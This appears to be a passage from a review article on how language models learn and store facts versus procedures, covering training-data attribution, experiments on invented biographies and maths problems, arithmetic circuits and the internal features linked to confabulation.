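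Removing training data and retraining the model gives stronger evidence than ranking the data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a 152-million-parameter model on web text and four kinds of arithmetic text. Three kinds showed whole calculations, written as worked examples in a fixed layout, as sentences ("Multiply by 2 to get 34") or as lines of code. The fourth gave single sums. The training calculations put multiplication before addition, and the test reversed the order.

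Lee and colleagues then continued training from the point where the skill had begun to appear, leaving out one kind of text at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. It solved 126 without the single sums, 139 without the code and about 144 without the sentences. The sentences and code set out the same kind of calculation as the worked examples, but only the worked examples used the layout of the test. A small model may therefore need practice in the test's format as much as it needs the procedure.

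### What low influence can hide

The answer to a reasoning question could be missing from the top 500 documents because the sample didn't contain it. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found lower-ranked documents containing a step of the calculation for 13 of the 20 sums, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations together, they found only three such steps. The low ranking of answers is therefore informative for sums but weak evidence for slopes and equations.

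They also consider a rival explanation, that models answer reasoning questions from documents so rare that the sample missed them. They reply that the top documents are plainly relevant, that the scores for similar questions agree, and that the control questions mostly do not show the same pattern. They think it unlikely that a model would need rare documents to subtract small numbers, which is convincing because small sums are common on the web.

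But if thousands of pages contain 7 − 4 = 3, removing one would hardly change the model's answer, even if it had memorised the sum. So when each document has little influence, the model may be applying a general rule or recalling a fact that was repeated many times. Repetition does not always hide a source, though. The height of Everest appeared in four of the seven most influential documents for the question about it.

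In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of failure by fine-tuning a model on invented information, so they knew which documents it had learned from. When one document stated each fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first for 70% of questions. When 50 documents stated each fact, only 45% of them ranked in the top 50. Gradient-based methods did even worse on invented rules, such as one that sends vehicles to different queues depending on whether they have stalled. None found more than 32% of the right documents, although a simple text search did well.

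One cause is that the standard training penalty produces a small gradient for any token the model already predicts confidently. The gradient is 1 − p times that of an alternative penalty Yu and colleagues tried, where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 99% gets a hundredth of the weight. A page containing 7 − 4 = 3 could rank low for this reason. Some of the contrast between facts and reasoning may therefore come from the tracing method.

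Influence functions can also miss the sources of facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences about particular facts, then studied the facts that the models learned only when those sentences were included. Among the ten sentences ranked most influential for each of these facts, at most 35% mentioned both of its parts, such as Paris and France. With Wikipedia as training data, about two-thirds mentioned only one. But results depend on the test. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that attribution methods found the documents behind facts better than text search did once the test no longer rewarded overlapping words.

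In the larger model, influence fell off slightly faster with rank for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This was unexpected, since one might think a fact depends on a few documents and a skill on many. For the questions the model answered correctly, the fitted curves imply that the top document had about nine times the influence of the 500th for reasoning and about seven times for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it. They also acknowledge that the difference could be noise, since the top document for one slope question was a page about a lunar eclipse.

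The rankings for the two models were also nearly uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 36 questions they shared. Ruis and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. But Lee and colleagues, who used a different attribution method, found correlations of at most 0.09 when they changed only the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser. Broad patterns across kinds of text did carry over between their runs. The finding that slope questions depend on explanations of slopes therefore seems more reliable than the rank of any particular page.

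### Code, fine-tuning and how-to text

Code ranked highly for reasoning questions. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with much programming content, supplied about ten times as many top documents as its share of the sample would predict. However, code was also over-represented among the documents that made correct working less likely, and among the top documents for control questions that needed no reasoning. Code clearly affects these answers, but the rankings do not show that it helps overall.

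Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning, which Ruis and colleagues had left out. In both mathematics and programming, examples from the same subject helped most, but examples from the other subject helped too. Guided by the scores, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on a difficult mathematics competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. These gains suggest that some skills carry over between the two subjects, but the study did not compare skills with facts.

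Another limitation is that Ruis and colleagues treated attention as fixed. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between positions in a text, and research on the circuits that models use for arithmetic has found that it plays a role there.

All these studies concern mathematics, code, grammar or short facts. Nobody seems to have traced a model's recipe or repair instructions back to its training documents, although the material exists. Chang and colleagues, who also tested the effect of repeated exposure to how-to documents, extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages. If the contrast between facts and mathematics holds for such text, a model's instruction to drain soaked lentils should depend on many recipes, while the cooking time it gives for an unusual dish should depend on a few. An influence study could test this by scoring each step separately.

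### Where wrong answers come from

Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong. For example, the larger model named the dromedary as the smallest member of the camel family, but the smallest is the vicuña. They compared how steeply the documents' influence fell with rank for right and wrong answers and found almost no difference, so the comparison does not explain the errors.

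In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training text for the sources of false answers. When models wrote programs, they sometimes imported software packages missing from the official Python index, but many of these names occurred in the text. The evidence is clearest for OLMo, whose published training data contained 28 of its 73 false names. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 appeared in a public corpus that may differ from its actual training data. Some names belonged to files within one programmer's project, and others were outdated or referred to a function inside another package.

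When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the training text often contained the right one. Limited memory is one possible cause of these errors, and it may also explain invented references. When models described meetings between historical figures who never met, the two names rarely occurred in the same document, so the models had probably made the meetings up.

A package name is an arbitrary detail within a procedure, and the OLMo result suggests that a model can get such a detail wrong by using a real name in the wrong place. But finding the name in the training data does not prove that the model learned it there. Ravichander and colleagues propose using influence functions to investigate further.

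## Experiments with models trained on controlled data

Tracing works back from a finished model through training data that researchers can usually only sample. In controlled experiments, researchers instead make up people, sums or programs, train a model on them and test what it has learned. If a model trained on the web gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have drawn the answer from a biography, or it may have seen the same question with its answer. When the people are invented, researchers know exactly what the model has read about them and how many times.

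### When a memorised fact stays out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, each drawn from a stock of about 50 templates. After training a 124-million-parameter network on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They then tested it with the same questions about the other half, who appeared in the biographies but not in the fine-tuning data.

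With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A network more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Varying the text made a great difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
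| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference with probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. When the model had seen one biography per person, a probe placed just after the name identified the employer about 2% of the time. Probes succeeded only when placed just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person, so it could not recall the employer from the name alone. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probe found all six attributes at the name almost every time.

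Varied biographies for some people also improved the answers about others, and so did mixing the questions into the training data from the start. With the questions mixed in, the model reached 86.6% accuracy even with one biography per person. The failure therefore comes from how the model stored the facts, not from a lack of capacity. Repetition may also not protect a fact from confabulation if every copy has the same wording. Models could have similar trouble using instructions that many websites copy word for word, although this experiment tested only biographies.

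### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how a model learned facts during training. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on about 32 biographies of each of 64,000 invented people, shuffling the sentences and drawing new wordings each time. They tested it on each person using wordings that had not appeared in that person's training biographies.

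The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned which values were common, for example that a major is one of 100 subjects. Its performance then plateaued for a long stretch before it began to connect particular people with particular majors. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model's attention gradually shifted towards the person's name when it had to predict an attribute. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed that this shift was important by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. The plateau was also shorter when some people were mentioned more often than others, or when training started with a small group of people. With 128,000 people in total, a model that started with a small group reached about 95% accuracy.

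They also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared nowhere in its training data. With no information about a stranger, the best the model can do is give each of the 100 majors a probability of 1%, for an average penalty of 4.6. If it instead gives one major 50% and divides the rest equally among the others, that major will be correct only 1% of the time, and the average penalty rises to about 5.2. The trained model became overconfident in this way. Its penalty for strangers rose above 4.6 shortly after the plateau, just as it began to learn about the people in its data.

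This overconfidence goes beyond what Kalai and Vempala's theory requires, since a calibrated model would spread its probability over many guesses about a stranger. A likely reason is that the training data by then contained no strangers, so the penalty did not discourage confident guesses about them. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people in its training data, so its probabilities gave some indication of confabulation.

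### Adding new facts by fine-tuning

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the strangers' biographies, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The novelty of the people seems to have caused the collapse. In another run, 120,000 people had each appeared only rarely in the training data, and the model was right about them half the time. Further training on the same people raised this to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

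Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with ordinary pretraining. They invented 3,000 people, taught the model about 2,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When all the questions about one attribute, such as college major, concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it knew. Accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real-world questions.

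Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found earlier that hallucination increases with the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. Dang and colleagues found that the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of fact also matters. A small number of unknown majors did much more harm when the fine-tuning data contained no known majors.

The two teams disagree about what goes wrong inside the network. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unknown people reduced the model's attention to names, and that keeping the output of the attention layers close to its earlier values limited the damage. In the smaller model, attention hardly changed. Zucchet and colleagues instead blame the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many facts. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention.

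Some of the tasks in Dang and colleagues' study combine a fact with a rule. In one, the model has to give the odd-numbered letters in the first word of someone's major. It recalls "Dentistry", spells it out and answers DNITY. Fine-tuning on such a task with unknown people lowered accuracy on the same task by about 26%. Accuracy also fell on other tasks, mainly those with similar wording. It fell by 17% to 19% on tasks with nearly the same wording, whether or not they had the same meaning, but by only 6% or 7% on tasks with different wording.

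These tasks resemble written procedures in that a rule operates on an arbitrary detail. A model that recalls the wrong major can spell it perfectly and still give a wrong answer. However, the study scored only final answers, so the figures do not separate failures of recall from failures to apply the rule.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model may also recognise a fact that it cannot produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models, two from each of four families, on 150 invented facts, each worded ten ways. One fact was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right.

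All the models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. At some points in training, they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, but the ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. One could not tell from the training penalty when the gap between the two abilities opened or closed.

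Davidson and colleagues then replaced each answer in the training sentences with a new one. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. The data included no statement that the old answer was now false. The same could happen when a program's menus change, since a new manual rarely lists every instruction that no longer works.

The gap also appears in much larger models. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. This fits the theorem of Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors in writing than in judging, although their test of judgment uses a model's probabilities rather than its answers to questions. The study covers only single facts, so it doesn't show whether a model could pick out an invented step in its own instructions.

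### Learning to solve invented problems

For procedures, the closest counterpart to the biographies is a set of artificial school mathematics problems. In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that can generate an unlimited number of them. For example, a problem might give each dance studio 17 school daypacks and each film studio 13 messenger backpacks, and set the number of film studios at Central High to the sum of those two numbers. The sentences come in random order, and many describe quantities that are not needed to answer the question. Numbers run from 0 to 22 and then wrap around, so 17 + 13 gives 7. This keeps the arithmetic easy, so the difficulty lies in choosing and ordering the steps.

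A model could do well by memorising solution templates and filling in new numbers. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to its template by removing the numbers and names. They sorted the templates into 23 groups using a hash function, which turns any text into a number in a fixed but seemingly random way. They used 17 groups for training and the other six for testing, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem. Even counting only solutions with 15 operations, there are at least 7 billion templates, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store.

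The model solved 99% of new problems of the same difficulty. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, it also solved about 80% of the hardest test problems, which needed up to 32. Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary step, even though it could not write out a plan first.

Probes of the model's internal activity suggest how it managed this. Before the model wrote its first step, the probes could identify which quantities the answer would need, with at least 95% accuracy in most tests. They could also identify which quantities depended on which others, including quantities irrelevant to the question. The training solutions never listed these dependencies.

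The same probes helped explain the model's mistakes. When Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes added a needless step to a correct solution. In half to five-sixths of these cases, depending on the test, the probe had marked the unneeded quantity as necessary before the model wrote anything. Wrong solutions often began when the model tried to calculate a quantity before working out the values needed for it. In these cases, the model's internal activity often wrongly indicated that the quantity was ready to calculate. Many of the errors therefore came from faulty planning rather than from chance in the choice of the next word.

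A number that the model writes too early is closer to a calculation error than to a confabulation, because the problem contains everything needed to work it out.

The mathematics model succeeded with new templates, while the other model failed with new people, as the distinction between rule-determined and arbitrary content would predict. But the mathematics model had an advantage, because each problem supplied all its numbers. It had to carry out a procedure without recalling any arbitrary details, whereas a model asked for a recipe has to supply the quantities itself.

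### Does reading a procedure teach a model to perform it?

The mathematics model learned from thousands of worked solutions, but much of the procedural text on the web describes what to do without showing it done.

*Tell, don't show* (2023) tested whether descriptions affect a model's behaviour when they conflict with examples. In one experiment, the model Llama-2 7B Chat was trained on conversations in which an assistant always refused to give medical advice. The data also stated that the assistant does give advice about certain parts of the body, none of which came up in the conversations. These statements made the model more likely to give such advice. The effect was small but systematic, and keyword matching could not explain it. In a second experiment, on predicting the gender of teachers in different countries, the effect of descriptions grew surprisingly little between models with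 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

Giving advice is a simple policy, but most procedures have several steps that depend on the input. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested such multi-step procedures using short, randomly generated programs. They trained Qwen models on the code of a program with an invented name, then asked what the program would return for a given number, without showing the code again.

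Training on code alone taught the models little or nothing about running the programs. Cook and colleagues then added an earlier training stage with 100 other programs, each shown as code with 30 examples of it running. With this stage added, Qwen3-14B ran the test programs correctly 37% of the time, though it had seen only their code.

For a model with this preparation, reading one program helped as much as seeing up to 100 examples of it running. When GPT-4o learned invented ciphers from examples that favoured certain shifts of the alphabet, it did worse on other shifts. It was more consistent across shifts when it read the code, and it did best with both code and examples.

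Even after the preparation, the models ran programs more reliably when the prompt contained the code than when they had only read it in training. They also learned better from code than from ordinary-language descriptions of the same programs, and they needed varied requests for the code during training. Similarly, varied wording in the biographies made facts easier to use.

A model can learn to predict the text of a program without learning to run it. It has to learn to run the program through practice, though it can learn part of that skill by practicing with other programs.

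### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on data that mixed a rule with arbitrary exceptions. The data consisted of 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could reproduce the wrong answer only by memorising it.

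The model first learned to add. After 4,000 steps, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never seen the correct answers. It began to memorise the errors only later. By the end, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers correctly. In Farné and colleagues' theory, a learner can also combine a rule with exceptions, but the two draw on different parts of the representation.

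In the trained model, they overlapped. Du and colleagues checked which first digit the model would give if it stopped at each layer. At the second of the later layers they examined, it gave the correct digit for about half of the memorised errors and the wrong digit for about a tenth. By the final layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The model was still doing the addition, then replacing the result with the memorised error.

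A second task showed that the memorised errors depended on the reasoning. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. When Du and colleagues removed the traces of Drew from the model's internal activity, the model also became much less likely to give a wrong answer it had memorised for the whole question, even though that answer could in principle be recalled without identifying Drew.

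The model learned the wrong answers in this experiment from its data, much as it might learn the advice to rinse raw chicken, so they are not confabulations. The result is encouraging for procedures, because a modest number of such errors need not keep a model from learning the rule. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2% and 10% of wrong answers, but they expect the rule to break down when errors become common enough. They also note that some networks memorise first and learn the rule much later.

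### One mechanism, and how far the results scale

The overlap in the addition model supports the idea that facts and procedures share mechanisms. A useful generalisation and a confabulation can also have the same source. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that fine-tuned models draw conclusions by associating concepts, whether or not one causes the other, and report evidence from five language models. For example, if everyone from a certain town in the training data speaks Breton and drives a red car, a model might conclude that a new person from that town does both. It would reach both conclusions in the same way, although only the one about language is reasonable.

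This matters for written procedures because a model can also invent steps by applying a rule too broadly. A model that has learned to soak dried beans, for example, may add a soaking step for tinned ones. Steps that follow from a pattern are more reliable than arbitrary details only if the model has learned where the pattern stops applying.

The findings about facts have the most support in large models. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion-parameter model and data on 20 million people, and Dang and colleagues repeated their main tests on a model with 32 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues also found the gap between judging and producing in commercial models. The sudden forgetting in the small biography model may be less typical. Zucchet and colleagues note that Hoyeon Chang's team saw more gradual forgetting in a large language model, probably because its training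 data changed less abruptly.

The evidence on procedures comes from a narrower range of models. Du and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with a network of half a billion parameters, again trained from scratch, and found the same correct answers in the early layers. Ye and colleagues observed GPT-4 calculating unnecessary quantities, as their small model did. However, they could not inspect GPT-4's internal activity, and they do not claim that their findings carry over directly to such models.

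The percentages should not carry over, since they depend on choices such as the number of invented people or the length of the problems. Invented data is also tidier than the web, where facts are connected, sources disagree and one page may mix rules with arbitrary details. A closer test of written procedures would use manuals for invented machines, in which some steps follow from how the machine works and others, such as the setting of a dial, are arbitrary. Researchers could then vary how often each setting appears and count the errors in each kind of step.

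## How facts and procedures are stored and computed inside the network

In the controlled experiments, rules and memorised exceptions overlapped inside the small networks. Researchers have also looked inside larger models trained on ordinary text, mostly while the models recalled a fact about a named person or added two numbers. If facts and procedures relied on separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to damage one ability and leave the other intact.

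### Looking up a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers for each token of the text. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, each list has 4,096 entries. The network's layers run in sequence, each revising the lists. In each layer, attention moves information between the lists, and the feed-forward part then revises each list using thousands of units called neurons.

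In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward parts store keys and values. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neuron's key is the input pattern that activates it, such as a certain topic or phrase. Its value is what it then adds to the token's list of numbers, which makes suitable next words more likely.

Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model to change where it located the Eiffel Tower, looked for facts in these layers with a method called causal tracing. Researchers run the model on a prompt that it completes correctly, then on an altered prompt that it gets wrong. They copy the internal activity from the first run into the second, one place at a time. If the right answer returns, the activity at that place carried information that the answer depends on. The method pointed to feed-forward layers at the last token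 of the subject's name.

Later work weakened the idea that each fact is stored in one place. Peter Hase and colleagues reported surprising differences between the places that tracing identifies and the places where edits succeed. A successful edit therefore shows that changing certain weights can change an answer, but the fact may also depend on other weights.

Recall also takes several stages. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) confirmed earlier findings about these stages in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Attention in the early layers first gathers the parts of a name at its last token. In later layers, certain attention heads (separate units within attention) extract the requested attribute and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This would explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's model could not name a person's employer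 when it had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, since the later heads would have had no employer to extract at the name.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Language models compute sums with the same components in a different order. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

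All three models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 and 56 share a position because both end in 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a generalised helix, and propose that the models add numbers by adding their angles on the circles, like turning the hand of a clock.

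Each step on the circle of ten is 36 degrees. To add 36 + 59, the model places the number 36 at 216 degrees (six steps) and 59 at 324 (nine steps). These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of a hundred, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The circle of a hundred would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten, which can therefore correct a small error.

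In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from the model's activity, the model got worse at addition by about as much as when they removed all its information about the number at that point.

They did not find out exactly how the layers combine the angles. They suspect that the network uses an identity from trigonometry:

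cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

With angles of 216 and 324 degrees, the right-hand side is (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. But the researchers could not isolate this calculation in the network. They also say the clock may be one of several methods the models use together. The helix explained division, multiplication and simple equations less well.

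### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama3, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

Nikankin and colleagues' main example is 226 − 68. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. None of them identifies 158 on its own, but together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers are enough for accurate arithmetic, and 91% of these fit a recognisable pattern. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage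 points from about 95%.

Problems that the model got wrong had, on average, more relevant heuristics than those it got right, but the neurons behind them together gave the correct answer slightly less support. The model errs when a wrong number scores slightly higher than the correct one, which differs from skipping a step in a written calculation.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers implements a heuristic, and it could do so by reading the circle with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such patterns matter but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still lack a unified account.

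### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and followed how the features affected one another. The model calculated along two paths at once:

- **The approximate path.** One feature responds to adding something near 57. It feeds another, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
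- **The exact path.** Features for the final digits activate one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The exact path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the model uses the same table elsewhere. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the publication year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for 6 + 9 was active too, although the text contained no sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

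### Is a set of heuristics a procedure?

These models do addition only partly in ordered steps. The layers impose a broad order, since the network has to bring the two numbers together before it can combine them. But most of the heuristics that produce the answer work in parallel, and the network sums their contributions. In Anderson's theory of skill, each if-then rule changes the situation for the next one. A heuristic neuron resembles such a rule but need not set up the next step.

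Davies's test for tacit knowledge, which requires one mechanism for all the cases of a rule, gives a similar result. The feature for 6 + 9 nearly passes this test for its own narrow rule, because changing it altered a date in a citation. Nobody has found a single component responsible for all addition. These models therefore seem to know many overlapping, narrow rules rather than one general rule.

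Such a collection can still solve sums the model has never seen, which a list of memorised answers cannot. But it is less dependable than the method children learn at school, and all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse with larger numbers. The models in both studies read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

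### Splitting the weights by curvature

The key-value idea applies to arithmetic as well as facts, so the two might depend on the same kind of weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this by deleting part of a model's weights and measuring what it could still do. They chose which part to delete by the curvature of the loss, which differs between directions of weight change. Influence functions also take this curvature into account.

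A memorised passage usually depends heavily on a few directions of its own, while a general ability uses directions that many texts share. Averaging curvature over many texts therefore makes the directions for memorised passages look flat. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. Deleting the flattest directions should remove memorised passages first.

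Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the open model OLMo-2 7B. They summarised each weight matrix by how its inputs and output gradients vary, as in EK-FAC. Each main direction of variation has a strength, μ for inputs and λ for output gradients. Each pair of output direction i and input direction j gives one component of the matrix, and that component's average curvature is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ.

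They kept the components with the largest products until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In a tiny matrix with output strengths of 3 and 1 and input strengths of 4 and 1, the products would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest is already 60% of the total of 20, so the other three components would go. Merullo and colleagues did this only to feed-forward weights in three of the model's 32 layers. Accuracy changed as follows:

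| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
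| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% |

Across the main tests, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its accuracy in logical reasoning, 93% to 99% in answering questions from a supplied text, 74% to 86% in recalling facts, and 66% to 74% in mathematics. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so small losses on a single test mean little, but the losses in recall and mathematics are too large to dismiss for that reason.

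Arithmetic declined along with factual recall, while logical reasoning survived. Arithmetic is a procedure, so it should have survived too if the network separated facts from procedures.

One word problem shows what the model lost. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and it wrote the same solution as the original model except that it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Some other answers differed more from the original, but this one suggests that a procedure can depend on both kinds of weights, with shared ones for arranging the steps and more specialised ones for carrying out some of them.

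Sums follow rules, but a network could still have memorised common ones, or it could need precise, specialised structures such as the helix. Merullo and colleagues cannot say which. They also tested a rival method that trains the model to forget chosen passages. This reduced recitation of training text to 6% but kept 90% of the accuracy on school mathematics, so removing memorised passages does not have to damage arithmetic. The curvature edit must have removed something else that arithmetic needs.

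The effect also varied by type of fact, with accuracy falling by 78% for companies' chief executives but changing by only a few points for countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues ranked these types roughly by how often the paired names occur together in training text, and accuracy generally fell more for the rarer types. Frequent facts may therefore rely on weights that the model also uses for other purposes. The singleton rate predicts that models confabulate most about rare facts, and this result suggests that rare facts are also more fragile once learned.

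Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled photographs, up from 10.5%. Du and colleagues' addition model calculated the right answer before replacing it with a memorised wrong one. A rule may therefore be easier to separate from its exceptions than arithmetic is from factual recall.

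Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, instead argue that reasoning depends mainly on one part of attention, the output projection, which passes on what attention has gathered. They copied these weights from a model trained for reasoning into a weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The weaker model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 7% to 20%, close to the stronger model's 23%. Replacing other parts reduced the score to zero. But the transplant no longer helped in models with 7 billion or more parameters. Shao and Wu also compared reasoning with fluent conversation, not with recall of facts, so their result does not show that reasoning and recall depend on different weights.

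### Familiar names and invented facts

The circuits that show how a model recalls facts don't explain why it invents them. To study this, the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know. When asked which sport he plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. When it had to complete a sentence about him outside a dialogue, it said that he plays pickleball.

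In a dialogue, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for familiar people and known answers suppress them, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for an unfamiliar name, Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

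The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. On this account, the model confabulated because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not recall one of his papers.

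Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responded to the film title "20 Angry Men" but not to the real title, *12 Angry Men*.

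Ferrando and colleagues changed the strength of these features to test whether they affect answers. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made refusals slightly less common and led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, which would make it harder for them to extract facts. Effects on refusal were weaker in the larger models.

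The features came from the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse to answer questions. Post-training therefore seems to connect an existing familiarity signal to refusal. Pretraining does not ensure that the model uses this signal to avoid confabulation.

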